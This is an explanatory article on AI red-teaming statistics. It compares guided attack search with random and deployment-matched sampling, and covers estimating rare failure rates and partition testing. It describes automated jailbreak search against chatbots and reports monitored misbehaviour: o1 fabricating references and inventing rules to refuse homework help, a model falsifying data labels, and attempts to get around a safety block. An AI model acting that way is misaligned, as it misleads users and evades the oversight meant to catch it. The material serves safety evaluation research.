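# Guided search and random sampling in AI red-teaming: which finds more failures, and how search distorts estimates of their frequency

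## Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave, for example by getting a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime. Testers want to find failures so that developers can fix them. They also want to know how often those failures will happen once the public uses the system, but the same tests rarely achieve both goals.

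Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in every 100,000 ordinary requests. A tester who sends it 2,000 ordinary requests has a 98% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. A colleague runs an automated search, a program that rewrites its prompts based on the chatbot's earlier replies, and gets the dangerous answer after an hour and 2,000 attempts. One failure in 2,000 attempts would give an estimated rate of 0.05%, which is fifty times the true rate. The colleague can't work out the true rate from the search time either, because the search might take ten minutes or a month on another chatbot with the same rate, depending on how clearly the early replies point towards the failure.

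Real measurements show a similar mismatch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared how often OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 broke the company's content rules in real use and on a set of hard prompts. In real use, 13.7 of every 100,000 replies broke the rules on violence and 11.4 broke the rules on non-violent wrongdoing, so the two problems were about equally common. On the hard prompts, the failure rates were 16.9% for violence and 0.0% for non-violent wrongdoing. The hard prompts came from real users, and OpenAI had picked them because they had made models misbehave before. This selection, even without a search algorithm, was enough to make the failure rates a poor guide to how common each problem was in real use.

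### A rate needs a distribution

The *reference distribution* is the distribution of inputs and outputs whose failure rate we want to know. It is usually the distribution found in real use, where each request is weighted by how often users send it and each reply by how often the model gives it. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one draw from the reference distribution is a failure. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides what counts as a failure.

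A failure rate depends heavily on the chosen distribution of inputs, as an example from conventional software shows. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) describes a program that takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The programmer has written "x + y > 3" instead of the correct condition, "x + y > 4", so the program fails when the sum is above 3 but no higher than 4. On a map of all possible inputs, these cases form a narrow strip across one corner. The strip is a *failure region*, a set of neighbouring test cases that all fail. It covers 3.5 of the map's 100 square units, so if all inputs are equally likely, p is 3.5%. With the same bug, p rises to 14% if users enter only numbers below 5, and falls to zero if they enter only numbers above 5.

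The same holds for language models. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly argues that the attack success rate, the main figure usually reported in red-teaming, estimates something definite only once the testers have specified a distribution over attacks and a concept of success.

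*Random sampling* means drawing test cases independently from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results. The distribution need not resemble real use; it could consist of random strings of characters. *Distribution-matched sampling* is random sampling from a distribution built to resemble the reference distribution. Williams and colleagues did this by taking real conversations with an older model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. People outside the company cannot see such conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024.

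*Guided search* is any procedure that uses earlier results, gradients, scores or a learned attacker to choose tests that the model is more likely to fail. (A gradient here measures how small changes to a prompt would shift the model's output.) One common form uses gradients to adjust the end of a prompt. Another uses a second language model as the attacker, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

### Which input arrives and which output comes back

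Users send a language model varied requests, and the model usually draws its reply at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on another. The probability that a particular input x leads to a failure is p(x), which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the elicitation probability of x. The overall failure rate p is the average of p(x) over inputs drawn from the reference distribution.

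Two models with the same average failure rate can differ in how their failures are spread across inputs. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of failing on any input. A tester who sends 1,000 requests, each drawn at random, will almost certainly see at least one failure from either model. If the tester instead draws one request at random and sends it 1,000 times, model B will still almost certainly fail at least once, but model A has only a 1% chance of failing at all. Searching for prompts that cause failures could therefore be very useful with model A, but it would not help with model B, because every prompt is equally likely to make it fail.

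*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) formally splits the total variance of a test result into *data variance*, which comes from the choice of question, and *prediction variance*, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. A single test of model A or model B has the same total variance, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, but it is all data variance for model A and all prediction variance for model B. Real models presumably fall in between. Collecting more replies to the same questions reduces only the prediction variance, so a tester can measure the failure rate on 50 questions very precisely and still know little about the next 50.

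Studies of rare failures differ in which kind of probability they estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how likely a random input is to make a model produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word). The model always outputs its most likely next token, so chance enters only through the choice of input.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the reverse by holding the request fixed and studying the spread of replies. They sent 313 harmful requests to several models without using any trick to get round the safety training. With one reply per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random replies per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once.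 A request counts towards the second figure even if 9,999 of its 10,000 replies were harmless, but the figure does show that one reply per request is a poor guide to whether p(x) is zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also fix the prompt, and estimate probabilities as small as one in a billion.

Jones and colleagues account for both the choice of query and the randomness of the reply. They estimate p(x), the probability that query x produces a failure, for each of many queries. They then use the distribution of those probabilities to forecast the chance that at least one of n queries will produce a failure, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p(x)) over the n queries. Williams and colleagues account for both more simply, by sampling one reply to each of many real conversations and counting the failures.

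### Draws, waits and clean runs

Most of the statistics in this subject grows out of one formula. A single random draw passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the chatbot that fails once in 100,000 requests, this gives:

| Random draws | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one |
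|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n queries is close to np while np is small, and people often use np as a shorthand for it. This approximation becomes inaccurate as np approaches 1. Angell and colleagues apply it to a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. That model will produce one failure a day on average, but the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%, so more than a third of days will have none.

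The first failure comes on draw number k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, a geometric distribution, so the average wait is 1/p draws. For the chatbot, that is 100,000 draws, but the waits vary widely. Half of all testers would see a failure within about 69,000 draws, and one in twenty would still have seen none after 300,000. Draws without a failure don't shorten the remaining wait, so after 100,000 of them, the expected wait is still another 100,000.

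Software testing researchers have names for these two quantities. The *P-measure* is the probability that a test set of a given size contains at least one failure. The *F-measure* is the expected number of tests up to and including the first failure. Chen and colleagues prefer the F-measure because testers normally stop at the first failure to start debugging, and because the P-measure doesn't distinguish a test set that catches one failure from one that catches twenty. For random sampling with replacement, the F-measure is 1/p, where p is the failure rate, and their experiments support this. One of their faulty programs, tanh, had a failure rate of 0.001817, which implies an average of 550 tests to reach the first failure, and they measured 558.

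Under random sampling, p determines both measures, and a tester can calculate p by taking the reciprocal of the F-measure. Under guided search, the F-measure depends on the search procedure as well as the model, so its reciprocal is not the failure rate that users will encounter.

If a tester sees no failures in n random draws, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This standard result, called the *rule of three*, comes from finding the rate at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution for small p is close to 3/n. After 2,000 draws without a failure, the upper limit is therefore 0.15%. The chatbot from the opening example would usually pass such a test, and the resulting limit would be 150 times its true rate. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, a tester would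 need 300,000 draws without a failure.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and Kaur credits the formal statement to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Kaur's exact calculation for a 1% harm rate gives 299 prompts, while the rule gives 300. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic when they note that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%.

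The rule holds only if the draws are independent and come from the reference distribution, so it does not apply to attempts from a guided search. The judge must also recognise failures. If it misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment does no harm, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

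### Search, sample, or search and correct

The case for guided search starts from the table above. When failures are rare, a tester with a few thousand random draws will see none and have nothing to repair. Wu and Hilton observe that once p is far below 1/n, the measured rate is almost always zero, so random sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from 10^−20. Developers of matched sampling accept this limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate its experiments could measure at about one in 200,000 messages, and describes the method as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement for it.

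Defenders of random sampling reply that search finds the wrong failures, or at least finds them in the wrong proportions. Software engineers had this argument long before language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes "debug testing", which probes a program for defects, from "operational testing", which runs it on the inputs expected in use. Frankl and colleagues write that debug testing may find more bugs, but repairing them is wasted effort if they hardly ever cause trouble in operation. Operational testing tends to find the most common failures first, and it also yields an estimate of reliability.

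Other researchers want to search first and correct the count afterwards. They sample from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then give each failure an importance weight, which is its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Wu and Hilton do this for inputs, as does *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026); Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues do it for outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and shift their sampling effort towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in failure. Williams and colleagues suggest that skewed sampling with a later correction could catch the rare failures that their simulation misses.

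Much of the disagreement is about facts. If failures lie close together, as they do in the strip of the two-number program, the results of earlier tests help locate the next failure. Adaptive random testing, which spreads its tests evenly over the possible inputs, depends on this clustering. If failures are scattered, earlier results help little. A guided search may also use far more computing time per test than random sampling does, so it may not find a failure with less computation even if its F-measure is lower. Reweighting can correct only for failures that are reached by sampling from the altered distribution, so the estimate omits any kind of failure that is never reached. One disagreement is about purpose, and experiments will not settle whether a developer should worry more about the average request or the worst one that a determined person could write.

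## The case for guided search

Supporters of guided search argue that serious failures are usually too rare to find by chance. But failures have causes and tend to recur in similar circumstances, so a program may be able to learn those circumstances and look there for more failures. Once a tester has found and confirmed one failure, the developer can start repairing it without knowing how common it is.

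Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use a self-driving car to show how much driving random testing could require. Suppose the manufacturer decides that one accident caused by the car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth releasing only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, and random testing would need at least 100 million miles to give reasonable confidence of that. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without an accident.

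Random test sets work well when no single mistake costs very much. If a is the largest possible loss on one example, then

n = a² × ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

random examples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the true average loss exceeds the measured one by less than ε. If the largest possible loss becomes 1,000 times greater, the required number of examples rises a millionfold. The formula covers the worst case, and fewer examples may do in practice, but the test set must at least be large enough to contain some of the catastrophes.

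Showing that a system can fail is simpler than estimating how often it fails, because one failure is enough. If a manufacturer says that its car never hits a wall, one collision disproves the claim, however the tester found it. The manufacturer can also replay the collision, work out its cause and check whether a repair has worked.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of program trained by trial and error in simulators. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. Each run began from a randomly drawn starting condition, which was the shape of the track for the driving program and the pose of the body for the standing one. Chance also affected what happened during the run, so a given start x led to failure with some probability f(x).

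If the testers had known f, they could have found a failure fastest by repeatedly running the program from the start with the highest f(x). They could not easily learn f from the finished programs, because those rarely failed. A typical humanoid program fell once in 110,000 runs, so even 300,000 runs, more than its entire training, would have produced only about three falls.

Earlier versions of the programs had failed much more often, and the researchers already had the training records. They trained a neural network on the last 150,000 training runs for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The network estimated the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the program's actions.

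A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose that f(x) is g(x) × h, where g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h is the weakness of the program. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. Those records provide little information about h for the final version, but h is the same for every start, so it doesn't change which starts are the most dangerous. A predictor can therefore be very good at locating failures even if it badly misestimates how often they happen.

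To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, scored them with the network, and ran the simulator only from the highest-scoring one. They repeated this until the program failed. Every track and pose came from the same distribution that random testing used, so the search could not produce one that random testing would never have reached.

The table shows the expected number of simulator runs up to the first failure (the F-measure). Figures are medians for five separately trained programs, with ranges in brackets.

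| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100-fold |

Guided search was also faster. Random testing took 2.7 hours to find a driving failure, while guided search took 1.1 minutes, plus five minutes to train the predictor. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours and guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes of training. With a tenth as many candidates to choose from, guided search still needed far fewer runs than random testing, though its medians rose to 23 runs for driving and 173 for the humanoid.

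The researchers also tried replaying the starts that had caused falls during training. For the humanoid, it usually took around 10,000 runs to find a fall this way. One program, however, had learned to handle all of those starts but could still fall from others, so the researchers had to go back to random draws.

Random testing was little help in choosing between programs, either. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid program, random testing had produced no falls in 36 of them by the end, so it could not rank those 36. They could also use the predictor to estimate p, by reweighting the results. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000. Even so, estimating how often the humanoid fell took about 450 times as many runs as finding one fall, which had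 taken only 33.

All these savings relied on training records. A developer has them, but an outside tester of a commercial chatbot usually does not.

### The most probable path to a failure

A search that is free to arrange the surroundings can make almost any system fail. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no self-driving system could avoid the crash. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. It works as follows:

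1. The tester builds a simulator of the system and its surroundings, with a probability model for everything left to chance, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles.
2. At each moment of a simulated run, a search program chooses these chance events itself. Its score for each choice is the logarithm of that event's probability, so unlikely events cost it more.
3. If the run ends in failure, the program receives a bonus. If not, it receives a penalty equal to the "miss distance", a measure of how far the run was from a failure.
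4. The program repeats this many times and learns to make choices that lead to higher scores.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the program scores highest by finding the most probable path to a failure. The miss distance lets the program distinguish a near miss from a run that was never dangerous.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They took 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, ran 2,000 search iterations on each, and found a failure in 18. When they compared the search with random simulation at equal computing time, random simulation found no failures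 at any time limit they tried.

The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded, not the risk of a near collision. In a conventional test, a later version of ACAS X failed in about 0.017% of almost six million random encounters. Many of the paths the search found were improbable, even though the method favours probable ones. In some, the pilot first manoeuvred sharply against the system's instructions, which pilots rarely do.

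The search was more informative about causes. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system instructed all three pilots to climb or descend at the same rate, so the aircraft drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The cause was a mechanism that coordinated aircraft only in pairs. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on a solution, which suggests that the search was finding faults engineers considered worth fixing.

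The computation needed to find a failure in the same system depends on the search procedure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of searching for a collision in simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In one scenario, a tree search, which branches out from promising sequences of events, needed 491 million simulator steps over 100 runs, while a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) needed 800,000. In another scenario, the tree search needed 1.85 million steps and the neural network needed 800,000.

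### Language models as attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, carried out an influential early test of these ideas on a chatbot. They built the chatbot from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher as the attacker too. The attacker wrote questions, the chatbot replied, and a smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. They compared four ways of producing the questions:

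- **Zero-shot sampling:** The attacker wrote questions from a simple one-line prompt. This was random sampling.
- **Few-shot sampling:** The prompt also included five earlier questions, chosen with a preference for those that had drawn offensive replies.
- **Supervised learning:** The researchers trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded.
- **Reinforcement learning:** They rewarded the attacker for drawing offensive replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting style. They tried three strengths of penalty.

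They measured diversity partly with Self-BLEU, which rises as the questions' wording becomes more alike, and partly by the share of three-word sequences that were unique. For comparison, they used questions written by paid human testers.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
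| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The most successful attacker was also the most repetitive. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. An attacker that keeps exploiting one weakness may miss others.

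Some of the failures suggested a fix. The chatbot kept telling an offensive joke about dyslexic people, and Perez and colleagues found that joke 546 times in its training data, where a developer could delete it. But they didn't need guided search to find failures, because failures were common. Their 500,000 zero-shot questions had already produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the comparison with much smaller models. Zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time and few-shot questions 14.7%. Reinforcement learning reached 68.91% when it started from an attacker trained on the few-shot questions, but only 4.15% when it started from one trained on the zero-shot questions. The second attacker had far fewer successes to learn from at first, which may be why it improved so little.

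### Guided and unguided attackers with equal budgets

Perez and colleagues did not count the attempts used to train the attacker. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving guided and unguided attackers 10,000 attempts each, counting those the guided attacker learned from. Both attackers built their instructions from the same public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. The unguided attacker combined these at random. Before each attempt, the guided attacker drew 500 random combinations, and a small neural network trained on the results so far picked the most promising one.

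Unguided attempts succeeded 8.8% of the time against Llama-3-70B, compared with 45.0% for guided attempts. The figures were 25.2% and 56.7% for Mistral-7B, and 18.3% and 55.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers barred the guided attacker from reusing a combination that had worked, so it could not raise its score by repeating one success. Both approaches took about the same time to run.

The guided attacker's successes on Llama-3-70B covered 1,052 different harmful requests, against 864 for the unguided one, though the requests were more alike. A setting that encouraged more exploration lowered the guided attacker's success rate to 15.5%, but its successes then covered 1,321 requests, which were about as varied as the unguided attacker's. Testers can therefore give up some of the extra failures to get more variety. The targets were all older open-weight models. The random combinations came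 from a collection of known attacks, so even the unguided attacker's 8.8% success rate doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for guided search on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the same number of queries, its guided search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while fixed attack templates found 18 and human experts found 12.

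Defences that passed fixed sets of tests have also failed once testers adapted their attacks to those defences. *CART* (2026) compares adaptive search with replaying stored prompts on several companies' models, and reports that the search exposed many more weaknesses in DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models, while Claude remained comparatively robust. A fixed test set could therefore make models look more alike than they are. *CART* also warns that the share of tests its search devotes to each type of risk does not estimate how common that risk is in real life.

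### Rarity, a usable signal and a reliable judge

The argument for guided search is strongest when failures are rare. A perfect search would find a failure on its first test, so search can reduce the number of tests needed by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the failure rate under random sampling. For the humanoid program, that limit was a 110,000-fold reduction, and Uesato and colleagues achieved a 3,100-fold one. Random attacks on Llama-3-70B succeeded 8.8% of the time, which limited any search to about an 11-fold reduction, and Zymet and colleagues achieved about a fivefold one. When failures are this common, a tester who wants only a few examples can find them by random sampling.

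Rare failures are also harder to search for, because the search needs some sign that it is getting closer. If every test before the first failure is recorded only as a pass, the results don't help choose the next test. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning from weaker programs, though they acknowledge that their method would not be enough if the final program failed in completely different ways. Lee and colleagues used the miss distance. Chatbot testers can use a judge's score for how close a reply came to being harmful, if the judge gives one.

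When the judge gives only a pass or a fail, a search can still learn from the pattern of failures, provided there are enough of them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, describe a search for questions that language models answer wrongly. Each question in its tree leads to follow-up questions, and the program keeps a count of how many it has tried, N, and how many the model got wrong, E. It then chooses the branch with the highest value of

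E/N + β√(ln M / N),

where M is the number of follow-ups tried from the question one level up and β is a setting that controls how much the program explores. The first term favours branches that have produced many errors, and the second favours branches that the program has hardly tried. This helps only if a question close to a known failure is more likely than average to fail, which was not the case for model B in the earlier example.

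Different models' failures seem to share some structure. When Zymet and colleagues trained their selection network on Mistral-7B and used it on Llama-3-70B without retraining, 25.4% of attempts succeeded. This was well below the 45.0% for a network trained on Llama-3-70B itself, but almost three times the rate for random combinations. Testers may therefore be able to use a weak chatbot to learn where a stronger one is likely to fail, much as Uesato and colleagues learned from early versions of their programs.

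Finally, the judge has to be accurate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, it adds about one percentage point to the failure rate in a random sample. A search that learns from the same judge may end up producing mostly the harmless replies that the judge flags. The judge that Perez and colleagues used agreed with human labels 84.5% of the time on a standard dataset, and they recommend that people or other classifiers check the failures whenever a judge raises many false alarms. Huang and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using only questions whose answers they can verify. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained their attacker with one judge and used separate detectors to measure its success on goals it had not seen in training. An attacker that had only learned to exploit the first judge's errors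 would have gained little in that test.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can flag unhelpful failures if failure is defined too broadly. Koren and colleagues counted every collision between the car and a pedestrian as a failure. In two of their three scenarios, the search found collisions that were the pedestrian's fault, which didn't show the designers how to improve the car. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. The researchers suggested extending its sensing range beyond the kerb.

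## The case for random and distribution-matched sampling

Random sampling requires no theory about where a system is weak. The tester draws inputs, runs the system and counts the failures. No draw depends on an earlier one, so a thousand computers can each run 100 tests at the same time, whereas a search needs some results before it can choose its next tests. Testers can also check one sample for many kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the same simulated replies, while a tester usually has to aim a guided search at one kind at a time.

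Supporters also value the simple statistics. If k out of n independent draws fail, k/n is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and the binomial distribution gives a confidence interval around it. The interval is valid wherever the failures lie and however the system works, provided the tester draws independently from the reference distribution, judges each reply correctly and fixes n in advance. If the tester instead stops at the first failure, after N tests, and reports 1/N, the estimate is too high on average, because an occasional early failure produces a very high value. For a true rate of one in 100,000, the average estimate is more than eleven times the true rate.

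### Choosing tests by group

Software engineers were arguing about random testing by the late 1970s. The main alternative was *partition testing*, in which the tester divides a program's inputs into groups that the program should handle alike, then tests a few inputs from each group. Partition testing differs from guided search because the tester can choose the groups before running any tests, but both rely on beliefs about where failures are likely. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the argument to two books. Thayer and colleagues (1978) recommended random testing for the final tests of a program, while Myers (1979) called it "probably the poorest" way to design test cases.

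Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared random testing with partition testing in simulations and experiments. With the same number of tests, partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a fault. They concluded that random testing would probably take less effort per fault if dividing up the inputs took much work. The findings surprised many engineers because partition testing uses knowledge of the program and random testing uses almost none. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the experiment and again found little difference.

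Partition testing works perfectly if every group is uniform, meaning that its inputs either all fail or all pass, because one test per group is then enough. But a tester who could show that the groups were uniform would be close to having proved the program correct, and would hardly need to test it. Once engineers know about a fault, they can easily define a group that would have exposed it, which Hamlet and Taylor compare to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it lands. They found that partitions help most when the tester bases narrow groups on specific, well-founded suspicions, such as a programmer's worry that a program will fail whenever two records compete for the same storage slot.

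Weyuker and Jeng (1991) worked out mathematically when partitions help and when they hurt. Suppose that a tester runs n₁ tests on a group with failure rate p₁ and n₂ tests on a group with failure rate p₂. The chance of finding at least one failure (the P-measure) is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂.

Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, 50 of which cause failures, and a tester can run only ten tests. The tester suspects that unusual inputs are more likely to cause failures, so they run five tests on the 100 unusual inputs and five on the 900 ordinary ones. If all 50 failures are among the ordinary inputs, the five tests on unusual inputs will find nothing. The other five each have a 5.6% chance of finding a failure, so the tester has a 24.9% chance of finding at least one. Ten random draws from all 1,000 inputs would have given a 40.1% chance.

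| Location of the 50 failures | Ten random draws | Five tests per group | One unusual, nine ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 100 unusual inputs | 40.1% | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Spread evenly | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| All among the 900 ordinary inputs | 40.1% | 24.9% | 40.2% |

The last column shows *proportional sampling*, which gives each group a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs. It never does worse than random sampling. The average chance of passing across the ten tests is 95% under both methods. The chance that all ten pass is the product of their separate chances, and a product of numbers with a fixed average is greatest when the numbers are equal, as they are for random draws. Any difference between the groups' pass rates therefore makes proportional sampling more likely to find a failure.

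Weyuker and Jeng had proved this for groups of equal size, and Chen and Yu extended it to groups of any size. Under certain conditions, proportional sampling is the only form of partition testing that does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are, and it samples the groups in much the same proportions as random testing would. A tester who departs from those proportions may gain a lot, as the 96.9% shows, but may do worse than random testing if they are wrong about where the failures are.

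Hamlet and Taylor see a bigger problem when all the tests pass. Tests that provoke failures do not resemble daily use, so passing them is little evidence of how the program will perform there. Once developers have repaired the faults that a set of tests exposed, passing those tests again gives no reason to trust the rest of the program. To be confident that a program will work in normal use, developers need tests that mimic that use.

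### Zero failures in how many draws?

AI developers often measure rare misbehaviour by plain sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes this as standard practice in safety evaluations of leading models and gives OpenAI's o1 and GPT-6 Astra as examples.

OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to monitor o1's reasoning and replies for cases in which o1 knowingly misled the user. The monitor checked 102,443 replies and flagged 180, or just under 0.18%. In 91 of these, o1 withheld information because of an imagined rule, such as a ban on helping with homework. In 43, it knowingly made something up, most often a reference to an article or book it could not look up. The remaining 46 were relatively harmless. The monitor found no case in which o1 deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request.

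OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several results of zero. In one test, a second model blocked an action as unsafe, and testers checked whether Astra would then try to get around the block. Astra never tried, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. No attempts in 300 runs would support an upper limit of 1% on the true rate, and none in 3,000 would support a limit of 0.1%.

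OpenAI also had Astra redo 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The safety lab Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause.

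The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence. For results of zero, this is the rule of three.

| What the testers counted | Draws | Cases | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1: replies flagged as deceptive | 102,443 | 180 | 0.20% |
| o1: deception not meant to satisfy the request | 102,443 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Astra: Codex tasks at level 3 or above | 54,218 | 34 | 0.083% |
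| Astra: Codex tasks at level 4 | 54,218 | 0 | 0.006% |
| Astra: false labels, ordinary prompt | 10,000 | 17 | 0.25% |
| Astra: false labels, harm explained | 20,000 | 0 | 0.015% |
| Astra-powered "dots" agents: misled by planted hints | 151 | 0 | 2.0% |

OpenAI reported the last result as a misalignment rate of 0.00%. That figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because if the true rate were 1%, a test of 151 tasks would still find no misalignment more than a fifth of the time.

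The o1 limits may not hold in real use, because OpenAI tested o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, on synthetic prompts rather than real conversations. A larger sample also cannot correct a monitor's mistakes. OpenAI's deception monitor was 92% accurate on a small validation set. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest replies, it would have raised about 8,000 false alarms. It raised only 180 flags in total, so it must have been far more than 92% accurate on ordinary honest replies, but we can't tell from the flags how many deceptive replies it missed.

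### Forecasts from real conversations

Synthetic prompts may differ from what users write, so OpenAI researchers began drawing their tests from real use. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described this approach, called "production evaluations", in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues tested it on a larger scale in 2026. In their simulations, the new model writes the next reply in randomly sampled conversations between users and an older model. The researchers search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then finalise the judge's instructions and use the share of replies it flags to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, they apply the same judge to its real conversations and compare the rates.

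The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts before the release. They revised them after the release, once they had made the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had seen the real failure rates.

The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened, in cases per 100,000 replies.

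| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
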